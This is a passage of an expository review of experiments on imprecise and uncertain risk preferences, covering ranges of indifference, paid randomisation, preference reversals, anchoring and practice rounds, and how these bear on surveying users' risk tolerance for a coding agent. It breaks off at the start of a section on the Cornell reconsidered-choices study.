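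To test the account, Butler and Loomes had 89 students and staff at the University of Western Australia go through such candidates one at a time and say whether each preference was definite or only probable. The "probable" stretch covered 21% to 28% of the steps. In separate choices for money, 45 people became steadily more willing to gamble as the odds got worse, and only two showed the opposite pattern. These results fit the account, but they would also fit people with firm, unconventional preferences and some vagueness around them. Butler and Loomes analyzed group patterns and didn't examine whether the least sure people were also the ones who violated the theory.

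Cubitt and colleagues tested this with two series of paired lotteries, one for the common ratio effect and one for a related effect that Maurice Allais described in 1953. They checked whether people with wider ranges were more likely to switch between the safer and the riskier option from one pair to the next. Two of the 24 tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance, and both were for the same step in the common ratio series.

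They also examined betweenness, the requirement that a mixture of two options should rank between them. When people valued a series of such mixtures, 35 of 39 broke this rule somewhere. Small errors could easily cause a violation, because the average valuations were close together and 118 of the 120 possible orders of the series' five options break the rule. Width predicted violations in only one part of the series, where people with wider ranges broke the rule less often.

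All this counts against the idea that being unsure is the main cause of the violations. The evidence is thin, though, because each test used about 40 people and could easily have missed a moderate connection. Researchers also disagree about how many of the apparent violations are real. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) collected valuations from 900 people online and found no systematic common ratio preference. They argued that noise can make choices appear to show one.

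Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, answer that tests based on valuations are themselves biased when people's answers are noisy. They prefer to check whether people choose the safer option more than half the time in one pair and less than half in the other. By that standard, 41% of 143 published experiments show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. The Nottingham rankings came from valuations, so noisy prices may have created some of the violations. If so, people with wider ranges should have had more violations, but the link between the width of a person's ranges and the noise in their prices was so weak that a sample of 40 might be too small to show it.

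Cubitt and colleagues see their result as favourable to theories in which preferences are precise but unconventional. However, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, report regularities that none of the prominent theories of this kind can explain. Whichever theory is right, a developer can't take a narrow range as proof of coherent preferences. Someone may be quite sure of each answer about a coding agent and still give answers that no single attitude to risk would produce.

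### From cash lotteries to a coding agent

Nobody in Nottingham earned anything by reporting a range honestly. Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who guessed the purpose of the experiment could have added a few "not sure" rows around a precise preference without losing any money. Butler and Loomes doubted that anyone could devise a payment scheme that rewarded honest ranges and was simple enough to work. The connections with the odds and with repeat answers make it unlikely that people invented their ranges to please the experimenters, but they don't show that each range began and ended in the right place. If Amara is unsure only between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500 to be safe, her agent will ask for approval far more often than she needs.

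People also gave their second answers within the same 90 minutes as their first. The experimenters think the filler tasks and the many tables in between make it implausible that people remembered their first answers. But people could reproduce a range without remembering it by using the same rule of thumb both times, such as marking everything within £2 of their best guess. They could easily keep using such a rule for an afternoon, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would still use it after a month, the gap between Amara's two surveys.

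The width of a range may also depend on the scale. Cubitt and colleagues note that other researchers who measured imprecision for lotteries with money prizes found different patterns on a money scale than on a probability scale. They therefore treat their widths as facts about valuations in pounds and don't assume that people would be equally imprecise about the same lotteries on another scale. In a coding-agent survey, researchers could ask how large a yearly risk people would accept to save 200 hours, or how many saved hours would justify a risk of 1 in 1,000. Both questions concern the same tradeoff, but a narrow range on one doesn't guarantee a narrow range on the other.

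It is also unclear what people mean when they say they are not sure. Cubitt and colleagues offer two interpretations. People may sense that they would answer differently on another occasion, in which case a range is a forecast of how much their own choices would vary. Or they may lack good reasons for either answer, like someone who is asked whether François Hollande is President of France and can't recall much about French politicians. The experiment can't separate these interpretations, because nobody asked participants how much they expected their answers to vary. The second is a little strained for a lottery that pays £35 or £17, since the person has every relevant fact. It seems more natural for a coding agent, because most users don't know how agents fail, how often backups work or how long it would take to rebuild a project.

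That difference limits how far the stable widths should reassure a developer. Participants learned nothing new about the lottery between the two tables, so they had no reason to become more or less sure about it. Users of a coding agent will learn something between surveys, perhaps because the agent has worked for months without trouble or has just deleted a folder. If Amara's range then narrows or moves, she may have good reason to change it, and the developer should use the new range.

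## Paying people to report ranges, and letting them decline to choose

Participants in the Nottingham experiment faced no penalty for marking extra rows as "not sure", so the ranges they reported are open to doubt even if the data are accurate. Other experiments have attached consequences to being unsure. In some, people who won't commit leave the choice to chance, and in another they give up some influence over what they receive later.

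### A number from 0 to 10 in every row

Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, changed the price list so that people no longer had to choose one option outright in each row. In one of their lists, the lottery was an even chance of $20 or nothing, and the sure amount rose from $0 to $20 over 19 rows. In each row, people entered a whole number from 0 to 10. Entering 10 gave them the lottery, 0 gave them the money, and 3 gave them a 30% chance of the lottery and a 70% chance of the money. If the experimenters drew that row for payment, they used the chances the person had chosen to determine which option the person got.

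Someone who follows expected utility has no use for the numbers in between. If the lottery has utility $a$ and the money has utility $b$, entering $k$ is worth

$$\frac{k}{10}\,a + \left(1 - \frac{k}{10}\right) b = b + \frac{k}{10}\,(a - b)$$

The person should enter 10 when $a$ is larger, because each extra point helps, and 0 when $b$ is larger. If $a = b$, every number is equally good, but this can happen in at most one row because the money rises from row to row. Anyone who mixes in two or more rows therefore violates the theory, provided they treat the draw and the lottery as a single gamble.

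Of the 148 students in the analysis, 72% mixed in more than one row of this list, and their ranges ran on average from $5.30 to $11.90. The share was 74% in a list that compared a lottery with a fixed $18, and 64% in a list that compared one lottery with another. Only 21% of the students never had a range. Even if we count only the rows where students entered 4, 5 or 6, which gave each option at least a 40% chance, 53% had a range in the first list, with an average width of $2.70.

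Of the students with a range in the first list, 73% had one that extended above $10, the lottery's average payout. A risk-averse person should take a sure $11 rather than mix it with the lottery, because any mixture pays less on average and adds risk. Yet the same students were typically cautious in ordinary price lists. Their switching points tended to fall around the middle of the whole range, and near the cautious end of the rows they had mixed most evenly. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that people may not be fully sure they should be cautious, but choose cautiously when they have to commit. If users of a coding agent do the same, a survey that requires a single risk limit won't show that they were also considering higher ones.

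The payment gives people less reason to be honest than it seems to. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that students who only wanted to please the experimenters would not have given up money over such wide ranges. But each row of the first list had only a 1-in-228 chance of counting, since the experimenters drew one of 12 tasks and then one of 19 rows. Suppose the lottery is worth exactly $8.50 to someone who pretends to be unsure by entering 5 in all ten rows from $6 to $11. They lose 65 cents on average if one of those rows counts, but their overall expected loss is only about 3 cents. People's numbers generally fell in an orderly way as the money rose, which is better evidence against carelessness.

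A habit of filling in tables could still explain part of the ranges' width. People with ranges mixed in 49%, 55% and 51% of the rows in the three lists. That share is suspiciously steady, like the quarter of the table that people marked in Nottingham.

Researchers often discard answers as mistakes when people switch back and forth in an ordinary price list. In this experiment, 45 of the 51 students who did so at least once (88%) also had ranges, and Agranov and Ortoleva think some of them may have been randomising in their heads. But 72 of the 97 students who never switched back (74%) had ranges too, so ranges were only 14 percentage points more common among those who did.

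### Keeping a comparison out of the estimate

Mixing can miss people who are unsure, since a person may not know which option they prefer and still not want a coin to decide. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore let people decline to rank two options. They recruited over 1,300 people online, 639 of them for the main experiment. Each lottery paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another if it was not. People compared 25 such lotteries with each of two reference lotteries. In each comparison, they could rank either lottery higher, rank both exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

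The payment worked like this:

1. The experimenters set aside a choice between two lotteries that the person would never see.
2. They took the comparisons in which the person had given a ranking or declared a tie, and left out every "don't know".
3. From these they estimated how much the person disliked risk, as a single number in a standard utility function.
4. They used that number to predict which of the two lotteries the person would prefer.
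5. If the person was due a bonus from this part of the experiment, they received the predicted lottery.

People who have a ranking should report it, because an honest ranking improves the prediction. Those without one should leave the comparison out, since a made-up ranking can worsen it.

In the main experiment, 39% of people answered "don't know" to at least one comparison. They did so in about 3 of the 50 comparisons on average, and "don't know" made up about 3% of all answers. These figures are much lower than the share of people who marked ranges in Nottingham, but the questions were different. Everyone who fills in a price list reaches the amounts where they find it hardest to choose, whereas these 25 lotteries were the same for everybody and included some that were plainly better or worse than the reference.

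The incentives are less reliable than the five steps suggest. Participants received only a rough description of the procedure. The 27% who clicked for details were about 7 percentage points more likely to withhold something, so understanding the rule may matter. Someone who leans slightly towards one lottery also has to guess whether reporting a weak opinion would help the estimate or distort it, because the instructions didn't explain this. The procedure in step 3 assumes that everyone has a complete preference about the choice that determines their payment, even if they have just said that they lack one about similar choices.

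Nielsen and Rigotti also tried a procedure that built one set of lotteries better than the reference and another set worse than it, then paid people with a lottery from one of these sets. This avoids assuming a utility function, but it might reward people for claiming preferences they don't have, because their answers affect which lotteries they could receive. Answers were statistically indistinguishable under the two procedures. That is reassuring about manipulation, though it could also mean that few people thought about the incentives.

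Several checks suggest that people used the options sensibly. When they compared a lottery with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. For a separate group of 200 people, the experimenters hid some amounts and replaced others with convoluted formulas, and 76% of the group declined to make at least one comparison. People also tended to declare ties between similar lotteries and to answer "don't know" when the lotteries differed more. If "don't know" only meant a close call, we would expect it more often for similar lotteries.

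In versions where the experimenters stated the probability that the word would be a verb, 37% of people still withheld something, so trouble guessing that probability was not the main reason people were unsure. Similarly, publishing a coding agent's exact failure rate would presumably help users who don't know how often agents fail, but some would still not know how much risk they want to take.

The same people also made all the comparisons without the two extra options. When they had ranked one lottery above the other in the free version, they chose the lower-ranked one 14% of the time in the forced version, and 95% of people did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that people have no ranking for more pairs than they realise, but accept that ordinary choice noise could produce the same reversals. Reversals were most common in the questions where other people most often said they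 didn't know, with correlations of about 0.8 for both reference lotteries. As in Nottingham, asking people whether they are unsure seems a good way to find the questions that produce unstable answers.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Economists became interested in paying for ranges largely because of an older puzzle called preference reversal. When offered a choice between a 70% chance of ¥24 and a 25% chance of ¥80, many people choose the first, safer bet, but they put a higher price on the second when they value each bet separately. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, trace the first reports to 1971 and note that the opposite pattern, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, is relatively rare.

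Butler and Loomes (2007) explained reversals by the imprecision of people's preferences, which differs between the two bets. In an invented example, someone thinks the safer bet is worth between ¥12 and ¥16 and the long shot between ¥10 and ¥30. The ranges overlap, so in a direct choice they have no firm ranking and may well take the safer bet. But if they price each bet at the middle of its range, the safer bet gets ¥14 and the long shot ¥20, which reverses their choice even though they never held two firm preferences that conflict.

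The account also fits what happens when people value the bets in probabilities, by saying what chance of winning a fixed, larger prize would be as good as each bet. A sensible answer lies between 0 and 70% for the safer bet but only between 0 and 25% for the long shot, so the safer bet leaves more room for imprecision. Most reversals should therefore run the other way, as they did in Butler and Loomes's experiment, which used the same two bets in Australian dollars. With money prices, 57% of people showed the usual reversal and 1% showed the opposite one. With probabilities, 4.5% showed the usual reversal and 20% showed the opposite one.

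Li and Loomes describe two other explanations. In one, people's preferences are circular. In the other, people construct their answers differently in each task, looking mainly at the prizes when they set a price and at the chance of winning something when they choose. To decide between these explanations, we need to know how wide each person's range is and whether it predicts what they do.

### A small charge for making up your mind

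Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, measured the ranges with 175 students in Dalian, China. The students chose between a bet and a sure amount that varied between questions. Picking either option cost ¥0.10, while letting the computer pick at random was free. The charge means that unsure people save money by admitting they don't mind which option they get, instead of tossing a coin in their head and reporting the result as a choice.

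Someone with a firm value for the bet would rarely use the free random draw. Choosing the better option gains them, on average, half the difference in value compared with the draw, so the charge for choosing is worth paying whenever the sure amount differs from the bet's value by more than ¥0.20. The charge alone could therefore produce a range about ¥0.40 wide, but the actual ranges averaged ¥1.35 for the safer bet and ¥4.74 for the long shot. Sixty-five percent of the students chose the draw at least twice in one or more of the four tasks.

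In a separate part of the experiment, the students had also said how confident they were about their choices, but earned nothing for admitting doubt. The amounts at which they were less than fully sure spanned ¥1.84 for the safer bet and ¥6.23 for the long shot, about a third wider than the paid ranges. This is the most direct answer to the sceptic in any of these experiments. It suggests that people exaggerate their doubt somewhat when they aren't paid, but that their reports are still informative. But the widths of each person's paid and unpaid ranges were only weakly related, with correlations of about 0.3.

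The long shot had the wider range in money and the safer bet had the wider range in probabilities, as Butler and Loomes's account requires. But the ranges did not predict who would waver when choosing directly between the two bets, which each student did nine times. If being unsure explains why people waver, only students whose ranges for the two bets overlapped should have changed their choice. About half changed it whether their ranges overlapped (28 of 56) or not (60 of 119). Of the 96 students who had a range for at least one bet, 49 had named a certainty equivalent outside the range for at least one bet.

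Shi and colleagues then simulated the experiment a million times to see how many reversals imprecision would produce by itself. When they assumed that choices and prices both came from a single set of uncertain values, an average of 10% to 25% of the simulated students reversed themselves, depending on the method, compared with 47.5% in the real experiment. The usual reversal was at most 1.7 times as common as the opposite one in these simulations, but about nine times as common in the experiment. When they estimated the randomness in choices and in prices separately, the simulated share of students who reversed themselves rose to between 40% and 43%, but the imbalance between the two kinds of reversal was still too small.

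Imprecision therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but people also evaluate a bet differently when they price it. Li and Loomes found a similar result with hypothetical delayed payments, where reversals remained about as common after they allowed for variability and imprecision.

Such reversals could easily occur with coding agents. A programmer might choose a cautious agent over a fast one when comparing them side by side, but be willing to pay a higher subscription for the fast one because the price question draws attention to the hours saved. Asking for a range of prices would not correct this. Shi and colleagues advise eliciting values in the setting where they will be used, so a developer setting a user's default should ask the user to choose between the options.

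### Do people mix because they like mixing?

People may also randomise because they prefer a mixture to either of its parts, as several theories of choice allow. In one of them, cautious expected utility, a person has several utility functions and judges each option by the least favourable one. A mixture can then beat both of its parts because it does tolerably well on every function, while each part does badly on at least one. On this reading, someone who enters 5 in a price list isn't unsure but wants an even mixture.

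Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested this by offering people their own mixtures. In the first part, people used a slider to combine two lotteries. Suppose someone chose 70% of lottery A and 30% of lottery B. In the second part, they might see A next to that 70–30 mixture and use the slider again. If they made the mixture because they liked it best, they should now move the slider all the way to it. If they basically prefer A, and the slider only reflects how often they would pick A in a noisy choice, they should again put more than half the weight on A.

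Only 14.8% of the relevant pairs of answers were consistent with a preference for mixing, even though Adeney also counted people who put 90% of the weight on their earlier mixture. Random slider positions would have been consistent with one 18.2% of the time. The result varied somewhat between the three versions of the experiment, each of which had 300 participants before exclusions.

| Version | Fits a taste for mixing | Fits noisy choice |
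|---|---|---|
| Slider | 14.8% | 75.7% |
| Slider, with notice that the mixtures would return | 23.7% | 75.7% |
| Ten repeated choices instead of a slider | 11.4% | 78.4% |
| Expected from random answers | 18.2% | 60% to 69% |

Some answers fit both readings, so the rows can add up to more than 100%. Telling people that their mixtures would reappear raised the first figure above chance, which suggests that some people in the original version didn't recognise their own mixtures. People also tended to put less weight on lotteries with more possible outcomes, and a mixture usually has more outcomes than the lotteries it combines. Both effects make the test understate a taste for mixing a little, but they seem unlikely to hide a strong and widespread one.

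The 75% figure overstates the support for noisy choice, because the test is so easy to pass. The test also can't rule out that people were unsure. Someone who has no settled ranking but leans towards A might put 70% on A the first time and 60% the second, and Adeney would count this as noisy choice. To detect missing preferences, Adeney let people skip a question and receive a mixture chosen at random. In the main version, people skipped 8.7% of the questions in the first part, and after skipping one they still answered 76% of the related questions in the second part. Adeney concludes that preference uncertainty explains little of the mixing, but also calls the skip rate a likely lower bound, since most people would rather set the slider themselves than accept an unknown mixture.

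This experiment used lotteries with similar average payouts, and none was a sure amount, so it doesn't directly explain the wide ranges that Agranov and Ortoleva found when people compared a lottery with money. Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that noise alone could produce such ranges, since choices should become less noisy as one option gets clearly better. The two findings are compatible if people use the numbers from 0 to 10 to show how strongly they lean. A 7 would then mean something like "probably the lottery", and a developer would be wrong to treat it as an instruction to toss a weighted coin.

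### What each method measures

| Method | What it costs to claim to be unsure | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 10 (Agranov and Ortoleva) | A chance of getting the worse option | Which options people will leave partly to chance, and probably how strongly they lean |
| Withholding a comparison (Nielsen and Rigotti) | A less informed choice on the person's behalf | Which answers people don't want others to generalise from |
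| A charge for choosing (Shi and colleagues) | Control over the outcome, in return for ¥0.10 | Where a choice is worth less to people than a small sum |

The two methods that rely on chance are a poor fit for the coding agent. A user who can't decide between a 1-in-1,000 risk to the project and 200 hours of approvals would probably still refuse to settle it by a coin flip, so low rates of mixing wouldn't show that users have firm preferences. Charging people to choose adds another problem, because ¥0.10 (less than two US cents) is trivial next to the loss of a project, and almost anyone with the slightest leaning would pay it.

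Letting people decline a comparison carries over better to AI feedback. The questions can be hypothetical as long as the answers have a real effect later, as they do when a personal agent learns from its user's answers and acts on them. But most RLHF raters judge outputs for a model that other people will use, so skipping a comparison has no downside for them and saves them time. Adeney made participants wait ten seconds before they could move on, whether or not they had answered. Without a similar delay, raters may press a "don't know" button because they are tired rather than because they are unsure.

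## Practice rounds before the real questions

Someone who presses "don't know" may be new to the question. If so, a developer could reduce the uncertainty with a familiarisation round, which gives people explanation, practice questions or experience of outcomes before the answers that count. Seeing the same price list twice did not narrow people's ranges in Nottingham, and group discussions helped little in the road-safety surveys. But people in these studies did not get to see what their choices led to and then choose again. Researchers disagree about what such practice can achieve because they disagree about whether people already have a preference to find.

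### Finding a preference or building one

The economist Charles Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have preferences but may not know them when they face an unfamiliar choice, and that they learn them through repetition and experience. If so, their early answers contain mistakes, which practice and feedback should remove.

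A year earlier, Slovic had argued in *The Construction of Preference* that people often form a preference while answering. When they price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds, but the starting amount still strongly influences the price. That could explain preference reversals, in which people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the one with a larger but less likely prize. In one experiment Slovic describes, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like restaurant dinners instead of money, which makes sense if asking for a price draws attention to money prizes.

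If people discover their preferences, enough practice should bring two groups that started from different irrelevant cues to the same answers. But if they construct them, the groups may settle on different answers. Each person's answers could become more consistent under either account, so we can't use consistency alone to decide which is right.

Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who loses money whenever two answers conflict has a good reason to make them agree, whatever they prefer. The penalties could therefore explain the consistency, although Plott's supporters could say that people had finally found out what they wanted.

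### An arbitrary first number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports experiments that come closer to separating the accounts. In the first, 55 business students saw six products and said whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy something. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers named $55.64 on average, while the fifth with the lowest named $16.09. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better of two wines above the ordinary one. Their prices were arbitrary in level but sensible relative to each other, which Ariely and colleagues call coherent arbitrariness.

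The next experiment tested whether the effect of the first number would fade with practice. In it, 132 participants listened to 30 seconds of a shrill noise. One group considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another considered the same question for 50 cents, and a third saw no price. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 more seconds, nine times in all. After each answer, the computer drew a price. If it was higher than their answer, they heard the noise and earned that price.

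These people knew exactly what they were pricing and got feedback after every answer. They asked an average of 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 and 66 cents for 60. But the gap between the groups that had started with different numbers did not narrow significantly over the nine rounds. Three other experiments gave similar results.

| What people decided | People | Starting number | Average answer after a low start | Average answer after a high start |
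|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for 10 to 60 seconds of noise | 132 | 10¢ or 50¢ | 40¢ | 60¢ |
| Payment for 100 to 600 seconds of noise | 90 | Three digits of their social security number, as dollars and cents | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| Bid for 60 seconds of noise in an auction | 53 | 10¢ or $1 | 67¢ | $2.11 |
| Longest noise they would endure to avoid a drink with vinegar in it | 59 | 1 or 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

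The auction is especially useful for comparing the two accounts. Participants bid in groups of six to eight and saw everyone's bids. Bids within each group moved closer together, as they should if people were learning, but groups with different starting numbers did not move towards each other. Someone who studied only one group might have concluded from the growing agreement that its members had found the true price of the noise.

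First numbers also influenced answers more than later ones did. In another experiment, 44 students considered prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different noises, in that order or in reverse. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three prices. Students who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45, even though they had just seen 90 cents. The first practice question in a survey about a coding agent could similarly influence all the answers that follow.

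But people with high social security numbers ranked the noise no worse than others did when comparing it with nuisances such as missing a bus. They seem to have known roughly how unpleasant it was, but not how much money would make up for it. The drink experiment involved no prices and still produced a large effect, so money isn't the only problem. A user deciding how much risk to accept for 200 saved hours also has to set an exchange rate between two unlike things.

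These results weaken a check suggested by the road-safety surveys: varying the benefit to see whether answers change. Someone who sees 20 saved hours and then 200 can easily scale up an arbitrary first answer. Ariely and colleagues cite research by Frederick and Fischhoff in which the quantity of a household good affected prices 2.5 times as much when the same person priced both quantities as when different people priced one each. Amara could therefore respond sensibly to a change in hours even if her starting level came from the first example she saw. The developer should also compare answers from respondents who each saw only one version.

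### How well the anchoring results have held up

Psychologists call such a starting number an anchor. Later researchers have often found weaker anchoring effects. Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* quotes a paper by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The lottery result matters most here, but Ariely and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which asking people whether a lottery was worth more or less than some number did shift the certainty equivalents they gave.

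Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, repeated parts of the 2003 work and urged caution about surprising first findings. They found some anchoring, roughly half the original size according to the outline *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015). Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that these results were entirely consistent with the original ones and that calling them a failed replication was a mistake. Both can be right about the numbers, because a smaller estimate may still be statistically compatible with a larger one. In a more recent experiment with a large sample, asking people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price did not affect the prices they later named.

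In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis describes a meta-analysis of 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept. The overall effect of anchoring was moderate and smaller than in the early studies, and anchors that weren't random had larger effects. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader meta-analysis, finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the anchors are random numbers. Paying people made no discernible difference in the first meta-analysis, but financial incentives were linked to weaker anchoring in the second.

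So the threefold difference in keyboard prices probably isn't typical. But the meta-analyses suggest that anchors have more influence when they seem meaningful, and a number in a survey about AI could seem more meaningful than a social security number. If a practice question mentions a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, respondents may reasonably take that as a hint about what is normal for a coding agent.

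### Paid practice before questions about death and injury

The closest test of a familiarisation round for questions about serious harm took place at Newcastle University in 2013 and was published in 2018. The researchers recruited 180 undergraduates, three quarters of them from economics programmes. They asked the students to imagine choosing between two jobs at the same firm, with the same pay, in different parts of a city. The jobs otherwise differed only in the risk of a road accident.

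Students first chose between a rise of 5 in 100,000 per decade in the risk of death and an equal rise in the risk of a serious injury. Most accepted the higher risk of injury. In a list of further choices, the added risk of injury rose from 41 to more than 14,000 in 100,000, while the added risk of death stayed at 5. For someone who switched to accepting the risk of death at 41, the researchers calculated that death was about 8.2 times as bad as the injury (41/5). Two other questions compared death and the serious injury with a milder injury.

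Before the survey, some of the students played games with a "money wheel". The procedure was as follows.

1. Each student received ten tokens worth £1 each.
2. They chose between two wheels, each with 100,000 segments. Most segments cost nothing, a smaller share cost three tokens, and the smallest share cost eight tokens or, in the last game, all of them.
3. The experimenters spun the wheel the student had chosen.
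4. The student then went through six pages on which the chosen wheel got steadily worse, and marked where they would switch to the other one.
5. A die determined which page counted, and the experimenters spun the wheel the student preferred on that page.

The treatment group played one unpaid game and two real ones, and the experimenters paid for one randomly drawn spin from the real games. The comparison group answered the same survey questions without playing.

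Practice significantly reduced the spread of the answers to all three questions. It also raised the average ratios, two of them significantly. The main reason was that fewer students treated equal risks of very different harms as equally bad, which is hard to defend when one of the harms is death. Practice did not significantly reduce the number who would accept almost any risk of the milder outcome to avoid a small added risk of the worse one, but a change of wording did. In half the design, the questions stated only the increase in risk, such as 5 in 100,000, and in the other half they stated the new total, such as 55 in 100,000. Fewer students took the extreme position when they saw totals.

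This is good evidence that practice with real money can affect hypothetical answers about injury, but weaker evidence that it helped people find preferences they already had. All the practising students faced the same sizes of loss, so the experiment can't show whether other wheels would have led them to other ratios. A game in which the large loss was only twice the small one might have taught people to treat death as less exceptional. Since the researchers didn't repeat the survey later, we don't know whether the improvement lasted.

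Follow-up questions may be a simpler remedy for refusals to trade. In *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, Cairns and van der Pol (2004) asked 203 university students about the timing and duration of future ill health. Each follow-up question depended on the student's previous answer, and by the end only one student had never traded one for the other. For most of the others who refused at first, the early questions had apparently not offered enough. A coding-agent survey could extend its list for someone who refuses every risk on it, though persistent follow-ups might make people feel that they are supposed to give in.

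### What repeated choices change

Most surveys can't afford a money wheel, so researchers have also asked whether answering a series of questions is enough practice. In one study, published in *Environmental and Resource Economics* in 2010, people made a series of hypothetical choices and reported how certain they were as they went. Their reported certainty suggested that they were learning. But the researchers found no significant effect of learning on the estimated preferences or on the variance of the choices, and further tests suggested that preferences were stable and coherent. People may have become surer because they got used to the task, without changing what they wanted. Another check found that the way of asking about certainty didn't matter, so the wording probably doesn't explain the result.

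*Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)* (Bateman, Burgess and colleagues, 2008) is much more favourable to Plott. The study used a common survey format that asks people whether they would pay a certain amount, then asks again with a higher or lower one. The first amount often distorts the second answer. Bateman and colleagues tested whether people have well-formed preferences from the start, discover them through repetition, or give consistent answers around an arbitrary anchor. They rejected the first and third possibilities. With repetition and learning, answers converged towards what standard theory predicts, and the usual anchoring disappeared.

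That is stronger evidence than rising consistency, because the anchor itself lost its influence. It also conflicts with the noise experiments, in which nine rounds with real outcomes made no such difference. Perhaps people find a sudden change of price suspicious or confusing until they understand the format, whereas understanding the format doesn't tell them what a minute of noise is worth. In *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV) using advanced information*, Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues therefore distinguish consistent values that people discover from equally consistent ones that depend on the preceding amount. A survey about AI would need to make the same distinction.

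### Rolling the dice before deciding

An experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in early 2022 gave people more direct experience of risk. Each of its 99 participants chose one of six gambles, all with an even chance of a higher or a lower payout. They then rolled dice 24 times and wrote down what they would have won. The experimenters assigned the gamble for 12 of the rolls, so that everyone tried each of the six twice, and participants chose it for the other 12. Finally, they chose a gamble again, and either their first or their last choice counted for payment.

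People were significantly more likely to become less cautious than more cautious, and men changed much more than women. Luck in the practice rolls had no effect on the final choice, so people probably weren't just reacting to wins and losses. They may have come to understand the payouts better, since only 68% correctly identified the gamble with the highest average payout. But writing down payouts 24 times could also have made the payouts stand out more, as Slovic's account would suggest. Because everyone practised, we can't tell how many people would have changed their choice without practice.

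Longer practice seems to have a similar effect. Ert and Haruvy (2017) had people repeat a price list of lottery choices 200 times with feedback, and they moved closer to choosing by average payout alone. In *Repeated experience and consistent risk preferences*, Charness and Chemaya report that repeated exposure to two standard risk tasks made choices more consistent and less noisy. They think measurements after practice represent people's preferences more accurately. That may be right for money, where the highest average payout is at least a sensible benchmark for small stakes, but there is no such benchmark for how a user should weigh saved hours against a lost project.

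*Measuring decision confidence*, by Qiu, Arts and Ong, provides a way to check whether practice makes people surer. Participants chose the probability with which they would receive one option instead of another, and separately reported how confident they were in their choice. The two measures had correlations of 0.86 to 0.89, and they remained closely related when the researchers varied people's experience, for instance by letting them watch the lottery's outcomes. A developer could therefore ask about confidence before and after a practice round instead of running the more complicated randomisation task. But this agreement doesn't imply that experience makes people randomise less, and someone who becomes confident in an arbitrary answer would appear to improve on both measures.

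### Which practice an AI survey can offer

A familiarisation round can teach three different things, and most of these experiments combined at least two of them.

**Practice with the answer format** has the most evidence from surveys. It can reduce noise, and in Bateman and colleagues' study it removed a kind of anchoring. It is also easy to add. A survey about a coding agent could begin with a price list about something familiar, such as how much extra travel time someone would accept for a cheaper train ticket. This shows people how to mark a range without suggesting a level of risk.

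There is less evidence for **practice with probabilities** on its own. The Newcastle students saw risks as parts of a wheel with 100,000 segments, but they also practised switching and lost real money, so the experiment can't show how much the wheel alone helped. Such practice should at least identify respondents who confuse a yearly risk with a risk per task. The developer could show respondents a picture of 1,000 projects with one marked as lost and ask what it means.

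**Practice with experienced outcomes** changed people's choices in the money experiments, where wins and losses are frequent. It is rarely possible for rare AI harms. Suppose respondents simulate 24 years with an agent that has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of destroying the project. The share who see at least one loss is

$$1 - 0.999^{24} \approx 2.4\%$$

The other 97.6% see only saved hours and may conclude that the agent is safe. Each person would need about 693 simulated years to have an even chance of seeing a loss. The developer could make losses more frequent, as the Newcastle researchers did in their game, where only two of the students who played got through all six spins without losing tokens. But respondents would then practise with a much more dangerous agent than the one they have to judge.

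A developer could let people experience the harm, though not how often it occurs, for example by deleting a practice project and having them spend an hour rebuilding it. They would learn how bad a loss feels, which most users don't know. But the people in the noise experiments also knew exactly how bad the noise was, and their prices still depended on the first number they saw. The developer should therefore randomly vary the risk in the practice questions. If people who practised with 1 in 100 later accept much higher risks than people who practised with 1 in 10,000, their answers partly reflect the number they practised with.

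## The Cornell experiment: showing people their inconsistent choices

People who practise still have to notice for themselves when two of their answers conflict. A researcher can instead point out the conflict and let them choose again. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with 596 students at Cornell University, who made hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. They use the term "reconsidered choices" for the answers people settle on after seeing their conflicts, and they assume that these are closer to what people would choose if they thought the matter through and made no errors.

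Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. The results below are for these 237, because their answers show how much of the effect lasted.

### One plan drawn in two ways

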